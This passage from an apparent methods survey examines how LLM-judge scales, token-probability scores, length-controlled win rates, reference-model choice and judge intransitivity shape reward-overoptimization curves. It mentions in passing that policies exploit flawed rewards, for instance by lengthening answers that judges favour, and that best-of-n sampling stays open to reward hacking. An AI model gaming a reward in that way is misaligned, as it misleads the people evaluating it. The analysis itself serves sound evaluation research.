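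Weaker judges were far more sensitive to the choice of scale. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 13 percent of GPT-5.4's grades and 99 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's moved by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the scale partway through a training run could therefore change the curve's shape without any change in the policy, as switching to a new judge version can.

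When a finer scale breaks ties, it may break them at random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models grade pairs of responses on 1–5 and 1–10 scales, then compared the grades with GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge and scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Ties | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
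| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the Llama judge, most of the ties that disappeared became agreements, so the extra grades added information. With the InternLM judge, agreement and disagreement rose by almost the same amount, so breaking the ties at random would have worked about as well.

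Adding points to the scale helps only if the judge uses them to mark differences that matter. Near the top, adding a requirement that good responses can still fail, such as preserving the details of a contract, usually works better.

### Expected scores from token probabilities

A single grade also hides how close the judge came to giving a different one. Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word, a number or a piece of one. The *expected score* is the average of the grades weighted by these probabilities:

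expected score = Σ s × p(s)

where s runs over the grades on the scale. Suppose that for one response the judge gives a 10 a probability of 55 percent and a 9 a probability of 45 percent, and that for another response the probabilities are 95 and 5 percent. The most likely grade is 10 in both cases, but the expected scores are 9.55 and 9.95. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument formally: keeping only the most likely grade discards information that the expected score can preserve.

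Girrbach and colleagues compared scores based on a judge's probabilities with ordinary 1–10 grades, using benchmarks where people or GPT-4 had already chosen the better of two responses. For judges with usable probabilities, the probability-based scores matched those choices at least as often as the grades did, and improved average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

How much expected scores improve an overoptimization curve depends on how the judge produced its original grades. If it always gave the most likely grade, expected scores may show a rise or fall that the original curve didn't show. If it sampled each grade from its probabilities, the average over many prompts already estimates the average expected score, so computing expected scores directly removes some noise but doesn't change the curve's underlying shape. Grading each response many times, as Son and colleagues did, has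 much the same effect but takes more computation.

Expected scores don't remove the ceiling. If the probability of a 10 rises from 99.9 to 99.99 percent and the remaining probability is on 9, the expected score rises by only 0.0009. A researcher could convert the probabilities to log-odds, which would rise from 6.9 to 9.2, but this works only if the judge's probabilities are meaningful at such extremes, and often they aren't. Girrbach and colleagues also asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These probabilities bunched too, mostly close to 0 or 1, and they tracked human and GPT-4 ratings much less well than the expected scores did.

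Some judges don't provide usable probabilities. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, failed in these tests because it didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number or a yes or no. Girrbach and colleagues got better results from it with a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate quality from the judge's internal activations. Probes require labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with most commercial judges.

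Token probabilities can also be hard to use in practice. A commercial interface examined in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for ten grades but may not be for a hundred. Some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so the first token alone can't distinguish the best grade from the worst. And if a judge reasons at length before grading, its reasoning may already have settled the grade, leaving almost all the probability on one token. Repeating the whole evaluation shows whether new reasoning would lead to a different grade.

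No calculation can recover a difference that the judge didn't register. If the later checkpoint's responses are better in a way that the rubric doesn't cover, both checkpoints can get the same expected score, even if it is calculated to many decimal places.

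## Can the choice of metric create or erase a peak?

Yes, but not just by stretching or squeezing the vertical axis. Let Q be a policy's overall quality at some point in training, and suppose a metric turns it into W = g(Q), where g always increases with Q. A checkpoint with a higher Q then has a higher W, so the same checkpoint is best on both scales. The slopes agree too:

dW/dt = g′(Q) × dQ/dt

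Because g′(Q) is positive, W rises when Q rises and falls when Q falls.

Saturation can still shrink a peak until sampling error hides it, and a coarse scale can erase a peak if every checkpoint gets the top grade. But apart from sampling error, neither can make a worse checkpoint score higher than a better one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have already argued about curves whose shape comes from the metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models score near chance up to some critical size and far better beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules produced these jumps. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of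 the others, then

accuracy = p^L

As single-token accuracy p rises from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3 to 8, 17, 33 and 59 percent. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like slow and then accelerating progress on five-token answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same outputs. GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when only fully correct answers counted, but they improved smoothly when the score was the number of wrong digits. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the abilities that annotators had labeled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade of either 0 or 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by deliberately choosing a sharp metric.

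Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2. The probability the models assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters, which remained under a continuous error score.

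So a metric artifact shouldn't be the default explanation of every odd curve, and rescoring the same outputs can test for one. The precedent is also limited, because p^L increases with p. Exact-match scoring can therefore turn a steady climb into a sudden jump, just as a win rate can turn one into a plateau, but it can't turn a climb into a fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises checking whether a claimed jump survives on a different subset of the test items as well as under a different metric, and the subset check matters more for peaks.

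### How averaging over prompts can move a peak

A benchmark's win rate is not σ applied to the policy's average quality. It is the average of σ(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the latent gap on prompt i. When the gaps change by small amounts Δrᵢ, the two measures change by

- mean quality: the average of Δrᵢ
- win rate: the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × Δrᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance of winning on prompt i. The win rate gives most weight to prompts where pᵢ is near 0.5 and almost none to prompts that the policy nearly always wins or loses. Both measures move in the same direction if the policy improves on every prompt or gets worse on every prompt, but they can move in opposite directions if it improves on some and gets worse on others.

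In the following invented example, a policy improves on most prompts and fails badly on the rest.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on 90% of prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gap on 10% of prompts | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| Mean gap | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Win rate | 73% | 84% | 86% |

Mean quality peaks at the second checkpoint, but the win rate keeps rising. Between the last two checkpoints, the failing tenth of prompts lowers the win rate by 5 points, and the other prompts raise it by about 6.5. A response can lose only one comparison, however bad it is, so the win rate would be practically the same whether the gap on the failing prompts were −6 or −100.

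The reverse can happen when a policy gets much better at things it already does well.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on half of prompts | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Gap on the other half | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean gap | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Win rate | 73% | 84% | 63% |

Mean quality now rises throughout, but the win rate peaks and then falls. Raising quality from 3 to 8 logits on half of the prompts adds only about 2 points to the overall win rate, because the policy was already winning 95 percent of those comparisons. The drop from 1 to −1 on the other half lowers the overall win rate by 23 points.

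Converting the overall win rates back into logits can't add or remove a peak, because the conversion is an increasing function and keeps the checkpoints in the same order. The first example becomes 1.00, 1.68 and 1.79, still without a peak, and the second becomes 1.00, 1.67 and 0.55, still with one. The disagreement shows up only in results for separate prompts or groups of prompts.

The first example requires an extreme failure. The mean falls at the third checkpoint only if the gap on the failing prompts drops below −9, where the policy would win about one comparison in 8,000. At −12 it would win about one in 160,000. No realistic number of pairwise verdicts could distinguish those two win rates, so a researcher who believes in such a peak needs evidence from another measure. The second example requires less extreme values, since any gap above 5 logits on the strong half keeps the mean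 rising.

Results on different prompts do seem to diverge during training. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 validation examples through a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, hiding an increase in loss on 27 percent of the examples. This loss measures how well the model separates a preferred response from a rejected one, so the increase doesn't prove that the model's own answers to those prompts got worse.

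Average grades can also hide disastrous answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, one such answer can lower the total by at most 9 points, and nine other answers can offset that by gaining a point each.

### How often, or by how much?

The win rate measures how often the judge prefers the policy's response, while mean quality measures how much better or worse the policy's responses are on average. Neither is a distorted version of the other, so a researcher has to decide which one matters.

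*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues for win rate on the grounds that an evaluation should reflect both people's preferences between responses and how often the model produces each response. Accuracy at ranking a stored set of response pairs fails the second requirement, because the model may almost never write the responses in that set. The paper proves that only win rate and its close variants, which apply some function h to each preference probability before averaging, meet both requirements.

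This result doesn't settle which of the two curves to trust. If h is the logit function and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding metric is mean latent quality, up to a constant. Both rows of each table above therefore belong to the family that the result supports. Giving the best response to every prompt maximizes both metrics, but they can rank imperfect policies differently, and every checkpoint is an imperfect policy.

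Win rate has an advantage when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of quality scores can reproduce that cycle, but a win rate against a fixed reference is still well defined.

Earlier theoretical work judged best-of-n sampling by expected true reward and found it suboptimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) questions whether a numerical "true reward" exists when people supply only comparisons. It judges best-of-n by win rate instead, measures the reward model's errors by how often it misjudges pairs, and finds the method optimal for a well-chosen n. Because the paper changes both the metric and the assumption about errors, the different result can't be attributed to the metric alone. Best-of-n also remains vulnerable to reward hacking at large n, so switching to win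 rate does not remove overoptimization.

The case against win rate is that it counts a trivial improvement the same as a vital one. Whitfill and Slocum describe two models compared on three prompts. Model B writes slightly better answers to two of them, and model A fixes a critical medical error in the third. B wins two of the three comparisons, although nearly anyone would choose A. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only the verdicts of such comparisons can always find the model that people would prefer overall.

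Their objection applies to latent quality too. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are close to 100 percent, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs a large gap of about the same size. A gap of −12 logits means that people would almost unanimously reject the response, but the response may be harmless. A response with a dangerous error could even have a small gap if most judges overlook the error.

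To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. In one high-value pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. In a low-value pair, both responses were accurate and one was more formal. The labelers reported that naming a price took only 6 to 10 percent longer than picking a winner. A model trained on the payments predicted payments for new pairs with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on ordinary choices, though the comparison favors the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data used in the test. The payments were also hypothetical, so the labelers may have chosen them carelessly.

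Win rate is a sensible measure for choosing the checkpoint that users would pick more often. It is a poor basis for claiming that optimization did no damage, because a policy that exploits a flawed reward may fail badly on a few kinds of prompt and do well elsewhere. Reporting the share of severe failures alongside the win rate would help reveal this damage. In the first example, if severe means a gap below −5, that share is 0, 0 and 10 percent at the three checkpoints.

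### What length-controlled win rates correct

Researchers often adjust the win rate, most commonly for length, because judges tend to prefer longer answers and policies learn to produce them. In an experiment in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a DPO policy's win rate peaked early in the first epoch, while its answers kept getting longer and its KL divergence kept rising.

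Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(policy wins on prompt x) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ × γₓ)

- θ is the policy's general advantage over the reference model.
- ΔL is how much longer the policy's answer is than the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so very large differences in length add little.
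- φ is the strength of the length effect.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt, which the regression estimates from all models on the leaderboard, and ψ is how strongly it affects this policy.

Setting ΔL to zero removes the length term. The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(θ + ψγₓ) over the prompts.

The correction works well in ordinary cases. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. But another GPT-4 version's length-controlled rate still went from 21.6 to 33.8 percent, perhaps because its concise answers left out useful content, which the regression can't distinguish from padding.

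Since the length-controlled rate depends on length as well as on the raw win rate, it is not an increasing function of the raw rate, and it can put the peak somewhere else. Results in *S-SPPO* (2026) give an example. They cover three rounds of training by DPO and by a variant called IPO, with average answer lengths in characters:

| Method and round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
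|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, round 1 | 20.4% | 23.8% | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.5% | 24.2% | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 23.4% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 2 | 23.4% | 21.1% | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 22.5% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

For DPO, both measures peak in round 2. For IPO, the raw win rate peaks in round 2 but the length-controlled rate falls throughout, so the length correction changes when the decline appears to start. This is probably because IPO's answers grew by 57 percent between the first two rounds. But these differences are small for 805 prompts. The final drop of 0.9 points in IPO's raw win rate is well within sampling error, and the total fall of 3.7 points in its length-controlled rate is about 1.8 standard errors if the checkpoints are treated as independent.

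A fall in the length-controlled win rate alone is harder to interpret. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) plots a fall for iterative DPO from 28.7 percent in the second round to 23.4 percent in the third. The answers may have become worse, or the policy may have kept winning about as often by writing longer ones. Plotting the raw win rate and average length as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

### When every answer is longer than the reference

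The regression can separate length from quality only if the data include both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, which statisticians call positivity. If a policy always writes more than the reference model, no comparison shows how the policy performs at equal length, and the regression has to extrapolate.

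The formula shows what goes wrong. Suppose that late in training the policy's answers are longer than the reference answers by between two and four standard deviations. The tanh term then lies between 0.96 and 1.00 on every prompt, so it is practically a constant. The verdicts reveal the sum θ + φ, but say almost nothing about how to divide it. If we ignore prompt difficulty and suppose that the sum is 0.3, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 57 percent, then the following divisions fit the data about equally well:

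| Length effect φ | Policy's advantage θ | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 45% |
| 1 | −0.7 | 33% |

If an earlier checkpoint had a length-controlled win rate of 50 percent, the curve might rise, dip or collapse at the later checkpoint, depending on a number that the data can hardly determine.

In practice, a penalty on large values of φ influences this choice. Dubois and colleagues added it to stop people from inflating a model's score by cutting most of its answers to a few characters while keeping the winning ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to short answers and predicts good results at equal length. This trick raised a win rate of 3.7 percent to a length-controlled 25.9 percent without the penalty, and to 12.2 percent with it. For a policy whose answers are always too long, the same penalty would tend to make the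 regression attribute the effect of length to quality, which could hide a late decline. The regression also fits a new φ for each model, so the size of the correction can change from one checkpoint to the next.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers made its responses 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its length-controlled rate by 7 points. That gain looked too large compared with the model's results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. But they didn't check whether the model's answers were always longer than the reference's, and the responses of other models in the same experiments lengthened far more without as large a gain. One model's responses grew by 12,669 characters, and its rate fell by 22 points. The length correction is therefore doubtful in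 this case, but it's unclear whether it made the rate too high or too low.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary DPO with an iterative version whose answers had grown to about 5,600 characters, while the reference model's were roughly 2,000.

| Measure | DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 30.4% | 57.6% |
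| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 29.6% | 45.5% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.50 | 6.41 |

The length correction removes 12 points from the final raw win rate but still leaves a large improvement, while Arena-Hard and MT-Bench show a slight decline. If the judges on those benchmarks also favor long answers, the extra length should have raised scores there too. But the benchmarks use different prompts, so the metric may not explain the disagreement. The decline on Arena-Hard is also only about 1.6 standard errors for 500 prompts, and MT-Bench has 80 questions. The results don't settle whether iterative training improved the policy, and the length-controlled win rate is weak evidence that it did because it relies on extrapolation.

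Collecting comparisons between answers of equal length is safer than extrapolating to equal length from other data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when its normal ones don't overlap in length with the reference's. This supplies the missing data, but a policy that writes well at 5,600 characters may write badly when told to use 2,000. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) instead prepares reference answers in several length ranges, so the judge can compare each response with one of similar length. The policy can then answer as it normally would, but a checkpoint that writes longer answers is compared with different reference answers, which may be easier or harder to beat.

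## How does the strength of the reference model change the curve?

Changing the reference model moves every checkpoint along the S-curve. A stronger reference lowers all the win rates, which can make a peak easier or harder to see, depending on where they started on the curve.

To see the effect, take a run whose true quality we know. Suppose it follows Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula with α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, and that the result is in logits above the initial policy:

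R(d) = d(1.5 − 0.5 log d)

Quality is 2.85 at d = 3, peaks at 3.69 at d = 7.4, and falls to 3.09 at d = 12. The table gives the win rates a perfect judge would report against four reference models, assuming all prompts are equally winnable.

| Quality of the reference | d = 3 | d = 7.4 | d = 12 | Wins lost after the peak, out of 805 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 1 |
| 0 | 94.5% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 15 |
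| 3 | 46% | 67% | 52% | 116 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2 |

The policy loses 0.6 logits after the peak in every row. The resulting drop in win rate is undetectable against the weakest and strongest references. It is about six standard errors against the reference at 3, but only a little over two against the reference at 0, small enough that a reader could easily dismiss it as noise.

The reference at 0 is as good as the initial policy, which is often the most convenient reference because the experimenter already has it. In this example, a reference of that strength barely reveals the decline.

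The reference doesn't have to match the policy closely. The fall would be largest, at 15 points, with a reference at about 3.4, halfway between the two checkpoints. The reference at 3 gives a fall of 14.4 points. With 805 prompts, the fall is statistically significant for any reference from about 0 to just under 7, though near the ends of that range a real experiment would fail to detect it about half the time.

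A very strong reference can also make small differences look large. If a plotting program stretches the last row to fill the chart, win rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 percent look like a dramatic peak, even though they correspond to about two, four and two wins.

No single reference suits the whole run, either. Against the reference at 3, the initial policy wins only 5 percent of the time, so the start of the curve is compressed near zero. A researcher can avoid this by switching references during the run and linking the results.

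### AlpacaEval's change of reference

AlpacaEval originally compared every model with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. On 3 January 2024, its maintainers replaced that reference with the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, they wanted to make the benchmark harder and to reflect the state of the art.

The documentation lists win rates against the old reference. Dubois and colleagues report raw win rates against the new reference for GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports one for Vicuna 13B.

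| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.4% | 6.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

GPT-4 now had plenty of room to improve, but the weaker models bunched at the bottom. Vicuna's lead over Alpaca fell from 44 points to 4. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was also in the bottom tenth of the scale, at 9.2 percent.

The new reference can't explain the whole change. If nothing else had changed and all prompts were equally winnable, every model would have dropped by the same number of logits, equal to the difference in quality between the two references. But GPT-4 dropped by 4.2 logits, Vicuna by 3.5 and Alpaca by 2.6. The maintainers had also switched the judge from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo and begun averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. With averaging, even a very poor answer gets a few percent of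 a win when the judge is unsure, which could have raised the lowest win rates. Differences between prompts could have had a similar effect.

Training experiments showed the same floor effect. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 2 70B on different instruction data. The copies won between 78.5 and 91.7 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, but only between 7.1 and 13.1 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. Nguyen and colleagues put the GPT-4 Turbo results in an appendix because they were "close together within a limited range".

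For these models, the harder benchmark was no more sensitive than the easy one. Most of them had won about 88 percent of the time and now won about 12 percent, and the slope p(1 − p) is about 0.11 at both points. A reference that they beat half the time would have more than doubled the slope. The best model under the old reference fell to third, but it trailed the new leader by less than a point. The judge was partly responsible for the narrow range of win rates. When Claude 3 Opus judged the models against the same GPT-4 Turbo answers, their win rates ran from 6.6 to 15.3 percent.

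### Why a middling reference works best

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference matters. They had five open-weight judges compare answers from every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Of these prompts, 500 are hard technical questions and 250 are creative writing tasks.

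For each judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to compute a full ranking from all the pairs. They then ranked the models using only their win rates against a single reference model and checked how well this ranking matched the full one. They repeated this with each of the 22 models as the reference.

The match was best for references in the middle of the ranking and worst for those at the top and bottom, so a plot of accuracy against the reference's rank forms an inverted U. The measure of accuracy was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as more pairs of models appear in the opposite order. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as judge:

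| Reference | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 231 | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (middle) | 0.957 | 5 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 61.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (weak) | 0.827 | 20 | 50.9% |
| o3 (strongest) | 0.818 | 21 | 45.5% |

OpenAI's o3 was the worst reference with all five judges. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, it put 39 pairs in the wrong order.

The reason is saturation. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, and a plain win or loss can't distinguish between models that all lost. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure the problem with *informativeness*, the share of all combinations of a prompt and two models in which the two models got different verdicts against the reference.

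The judges could give either side a clear or slight win, or declare a tie. This scale made o3 considerably more informative as a reference, because two models that both lost to it still counted as an informative pair if only one lost narrowly. With plain wins and losses, o3's informativeness would have been below 20 percent, because only a third of the prompts could separate any models and those could separate only about half the pairs. A standard win rate treats narrow and clear losses alike, so a badly chosen reference reduces its informativeness more than these results suggest.

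Informativeness is closely related to the slope of the S-curve. If two checkpoints each have a chance p of beating the reference, and their results are independent, they get different verdicts with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is twice the slope. It is 50 percent when the match is even, 9.5 percent when both win 95 percent of the time, and 2 percent when both win 99 percent.

High informativeness doesn't guarantee a good reference, because the measure counts differing verdicts whether or not they are correct. A judge that tossed a coin would produce a score of 50 percent. In the data, informativeness accounted for 59 percent of the variation in how well references reproduced the full ranking.

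The choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared all pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in their τ with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. With the judge held fixed, the best and worst references differed by 0.18 to 0.31. Even with all 750 prompts, o3's ranking still agreed with the human ranking much less than average.

Qwen3 235B was one of the worst references for reproducing DeepSeek-V3's full ranking, with a τ of 0.844, but one of the best for matching the human ranking, with a τ of 0.571. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking reached only 0.495 against the human ranking, so a reference that reproduces the judge's ranking may not reproduce the human one.

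Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the analysis with eleven models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Using Mixtral 8x22B, a middling model, as the reference put one of the 55 pairs of models in the wrong order. Using Falcon 40B, a weak model, put eleven in the wrong order, and using GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the version that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its reference, put six.

These findings concern rankings of different models, so applying them to checkpoints from one training run is an inference. It seems safe for saturation, because the arithmetic is the same. Which reference counts as "middling" also depends on the models being compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best reference for a group of strong models is strong, and by the same logic the best reference for finding a peak is about as good as the checkpoints near it. But neighbouring checkpoints tend to write similar answers,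 so they will probably get the same verdict more often than unrelated models do, and informativeness may then be low with any reference.

A small trial can be enough to find a suitable reference model. In a trial with only ten prompts and as few as three models to compare, the estimated informativeness of each reference correlated strongly with the full results, and the strongest and weakest references consistently ranked among the three least informative.

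### When the reference changes the shape

If all prompts are equally winnable and the judge is consistent, changing the reference can hide a peak but can't move it.

This no longer holds when the policy improves on some prompts and gets worse on others. The policy in the earlier example gets much better on half of the prompts and eventually worse on the other half. We can also compare it with a second reference that is 5 logits stronger on every prompt.

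| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the weaker reference, half of prompts | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Gap to the weaker reference, other half | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Win rate against the weaker reference | 73% | 84% | 63% |
| Win rate against the stronger reference | 2% | 7% | 48% |

Although the judge makes no mistakes, the win rate peaks against the weaker reference and climbs throughout against the stronger one. The curve for the weaker reference mainly reflects the policy's decline on the second half of the prompts. Against the stronger reference, the policy was already losing on that half, so the curve reflects only the improvement on the first half. A peak therefore depends on which reference the policy is compared with, and a researcher should check it against another reference before calling it a peak in quality.

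An inconsistent judge can have the same effect even if all prompts are alike. Preferences are *transitive* if a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Bradley-Terry model assumes something stronger, that the sizes of the gaps add up. AlpacaEval's length regression depends on this when it predicts how a model would do against a reference that it has never faced. To allow for a judge that breaks the rule, we can add a term to the gap:

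measured gap = r(policy) − r(reference) + e(policy, reference)

Here e is the amount by which the judge favours the policy in this pairing, beyond what the two quality scores explain. When e is zero, a new reference shifts the whole curve up or down in logits without changing its shape. When e changes during training, it bends the curve.

For example, suppose a policy starts using bullet points. The judge might favor them when the reference writes in paragraphs, but not when the reference also uses bullet points. If true quality falls by 0.1 logits and e rises by 0.2 against the first reference only, the curve against that reference goes up while the curve against the second goes down.

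### How consistent are judges?

Xu and colleagues tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judged every pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities, treated averages between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as ties, and looked for prompts on which the verdicts on three models were inconsistent with one another.

| Share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
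|---|---|---|
| Three models far apart in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Three models close in quality | 8.5% | 20.9% |
| Far apart, with no ties allowed for | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Close, with no ties allowed for | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The first two rows exaggerate the problem. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C with 52 percent probability each, both comparisons count as ties. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts 54 percent for A against C, which counts as a win, so Xu and colleagues' rule labels a consistent judge as inconsistent. The last two rows avoid this but may miss a judge that is merely unsure. The low figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo probably don't mean it judged well, since swapping the order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96 percent of prompts.

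Most of GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency also came from the order of the answers. In the trio of close models, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 68 prompts, and on 67 of them swapping the order changed at least one preference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is also somewhat intransitive, but only one prompt in this trio supports that. Asking the judge to explain itself before choosing made its preferences less sensitive to order, but the number of prompts with inconsistent verdicts rose from 68 to 153.

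Averaging over prompts removed the worst of the intransitivity. When Xu and colleagues showed the judge the answers in both orders and repeated the calls, no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. When they used a single call with the answers in random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Smaller discrepancies remained even with the careful procedure. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50 percent, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. It won 72 percent, a difference of 0.19 logits, which is enough to hide a slight decline but not the fall of 0.6 in the four-reference example. The judge may still be consistent, because the same numbers could arise if the three models were good at different prompts.

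Such discrepancies affect rankings, whatever their cause. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, and only 20 percent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61 percent of positions. Exact position is a strict test, since two models of similar strength can swap places and both count as changed. But neighbouring checkpoints are also similar in strength, so their order may depend on the reference too.

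A reference close to the policy gives the most sensitive win rate, but GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when the models were close. The sensitivity is usually worth the inconsistency, and showing the judge the two responses in both orders makes it more consistent. For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut the number of inconsistent prompts by 17 to 44 percent compared with choosing the order at random.

### Tournaments instead of one reference

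Another option is to drop the fixed reference. In a *round-robin tournament*, the judge compares every model with every other, and the Bradley-Terry model finds the quality scores that best fit all the results. A model's score then no longer depends on how the judge treats one opponent. Models that are far apart in quality can still be compared through the ones in between.

Xu and colleagues compared their tournament ranking of the 20 models with Chatbot Arena's.

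| Pairs in a different order from Chatbot Arena, out of 190 | One reference | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 35 | 30 |
| Length-controlled results | 17 | 13 |

The tournament helped in both cases, but only by four or five pairs, and it can't correct a bias that the judge applies to every pairing. Controlling for length helped far more, which suggests that the judge's bias toward long answers distorted the results here more than using a single reference did.

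The main drawback of a round-robin is that each new model must be compared with all the others. Xu and colleagues also tried a format that needs fewer comparisons, based on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. A new model is first compared with a random model to get a rough estimate of its quality. It is then compared with the model whose score is closest to that estimate, the estimate is updated, and the process repeats. The number of opponents grows only as log₂ M for a leaderboard of M models, so a new model on a leaderboard of 20 needs 5 opponents instead of 20. The resulting rankings matched Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as the full round-robin did.

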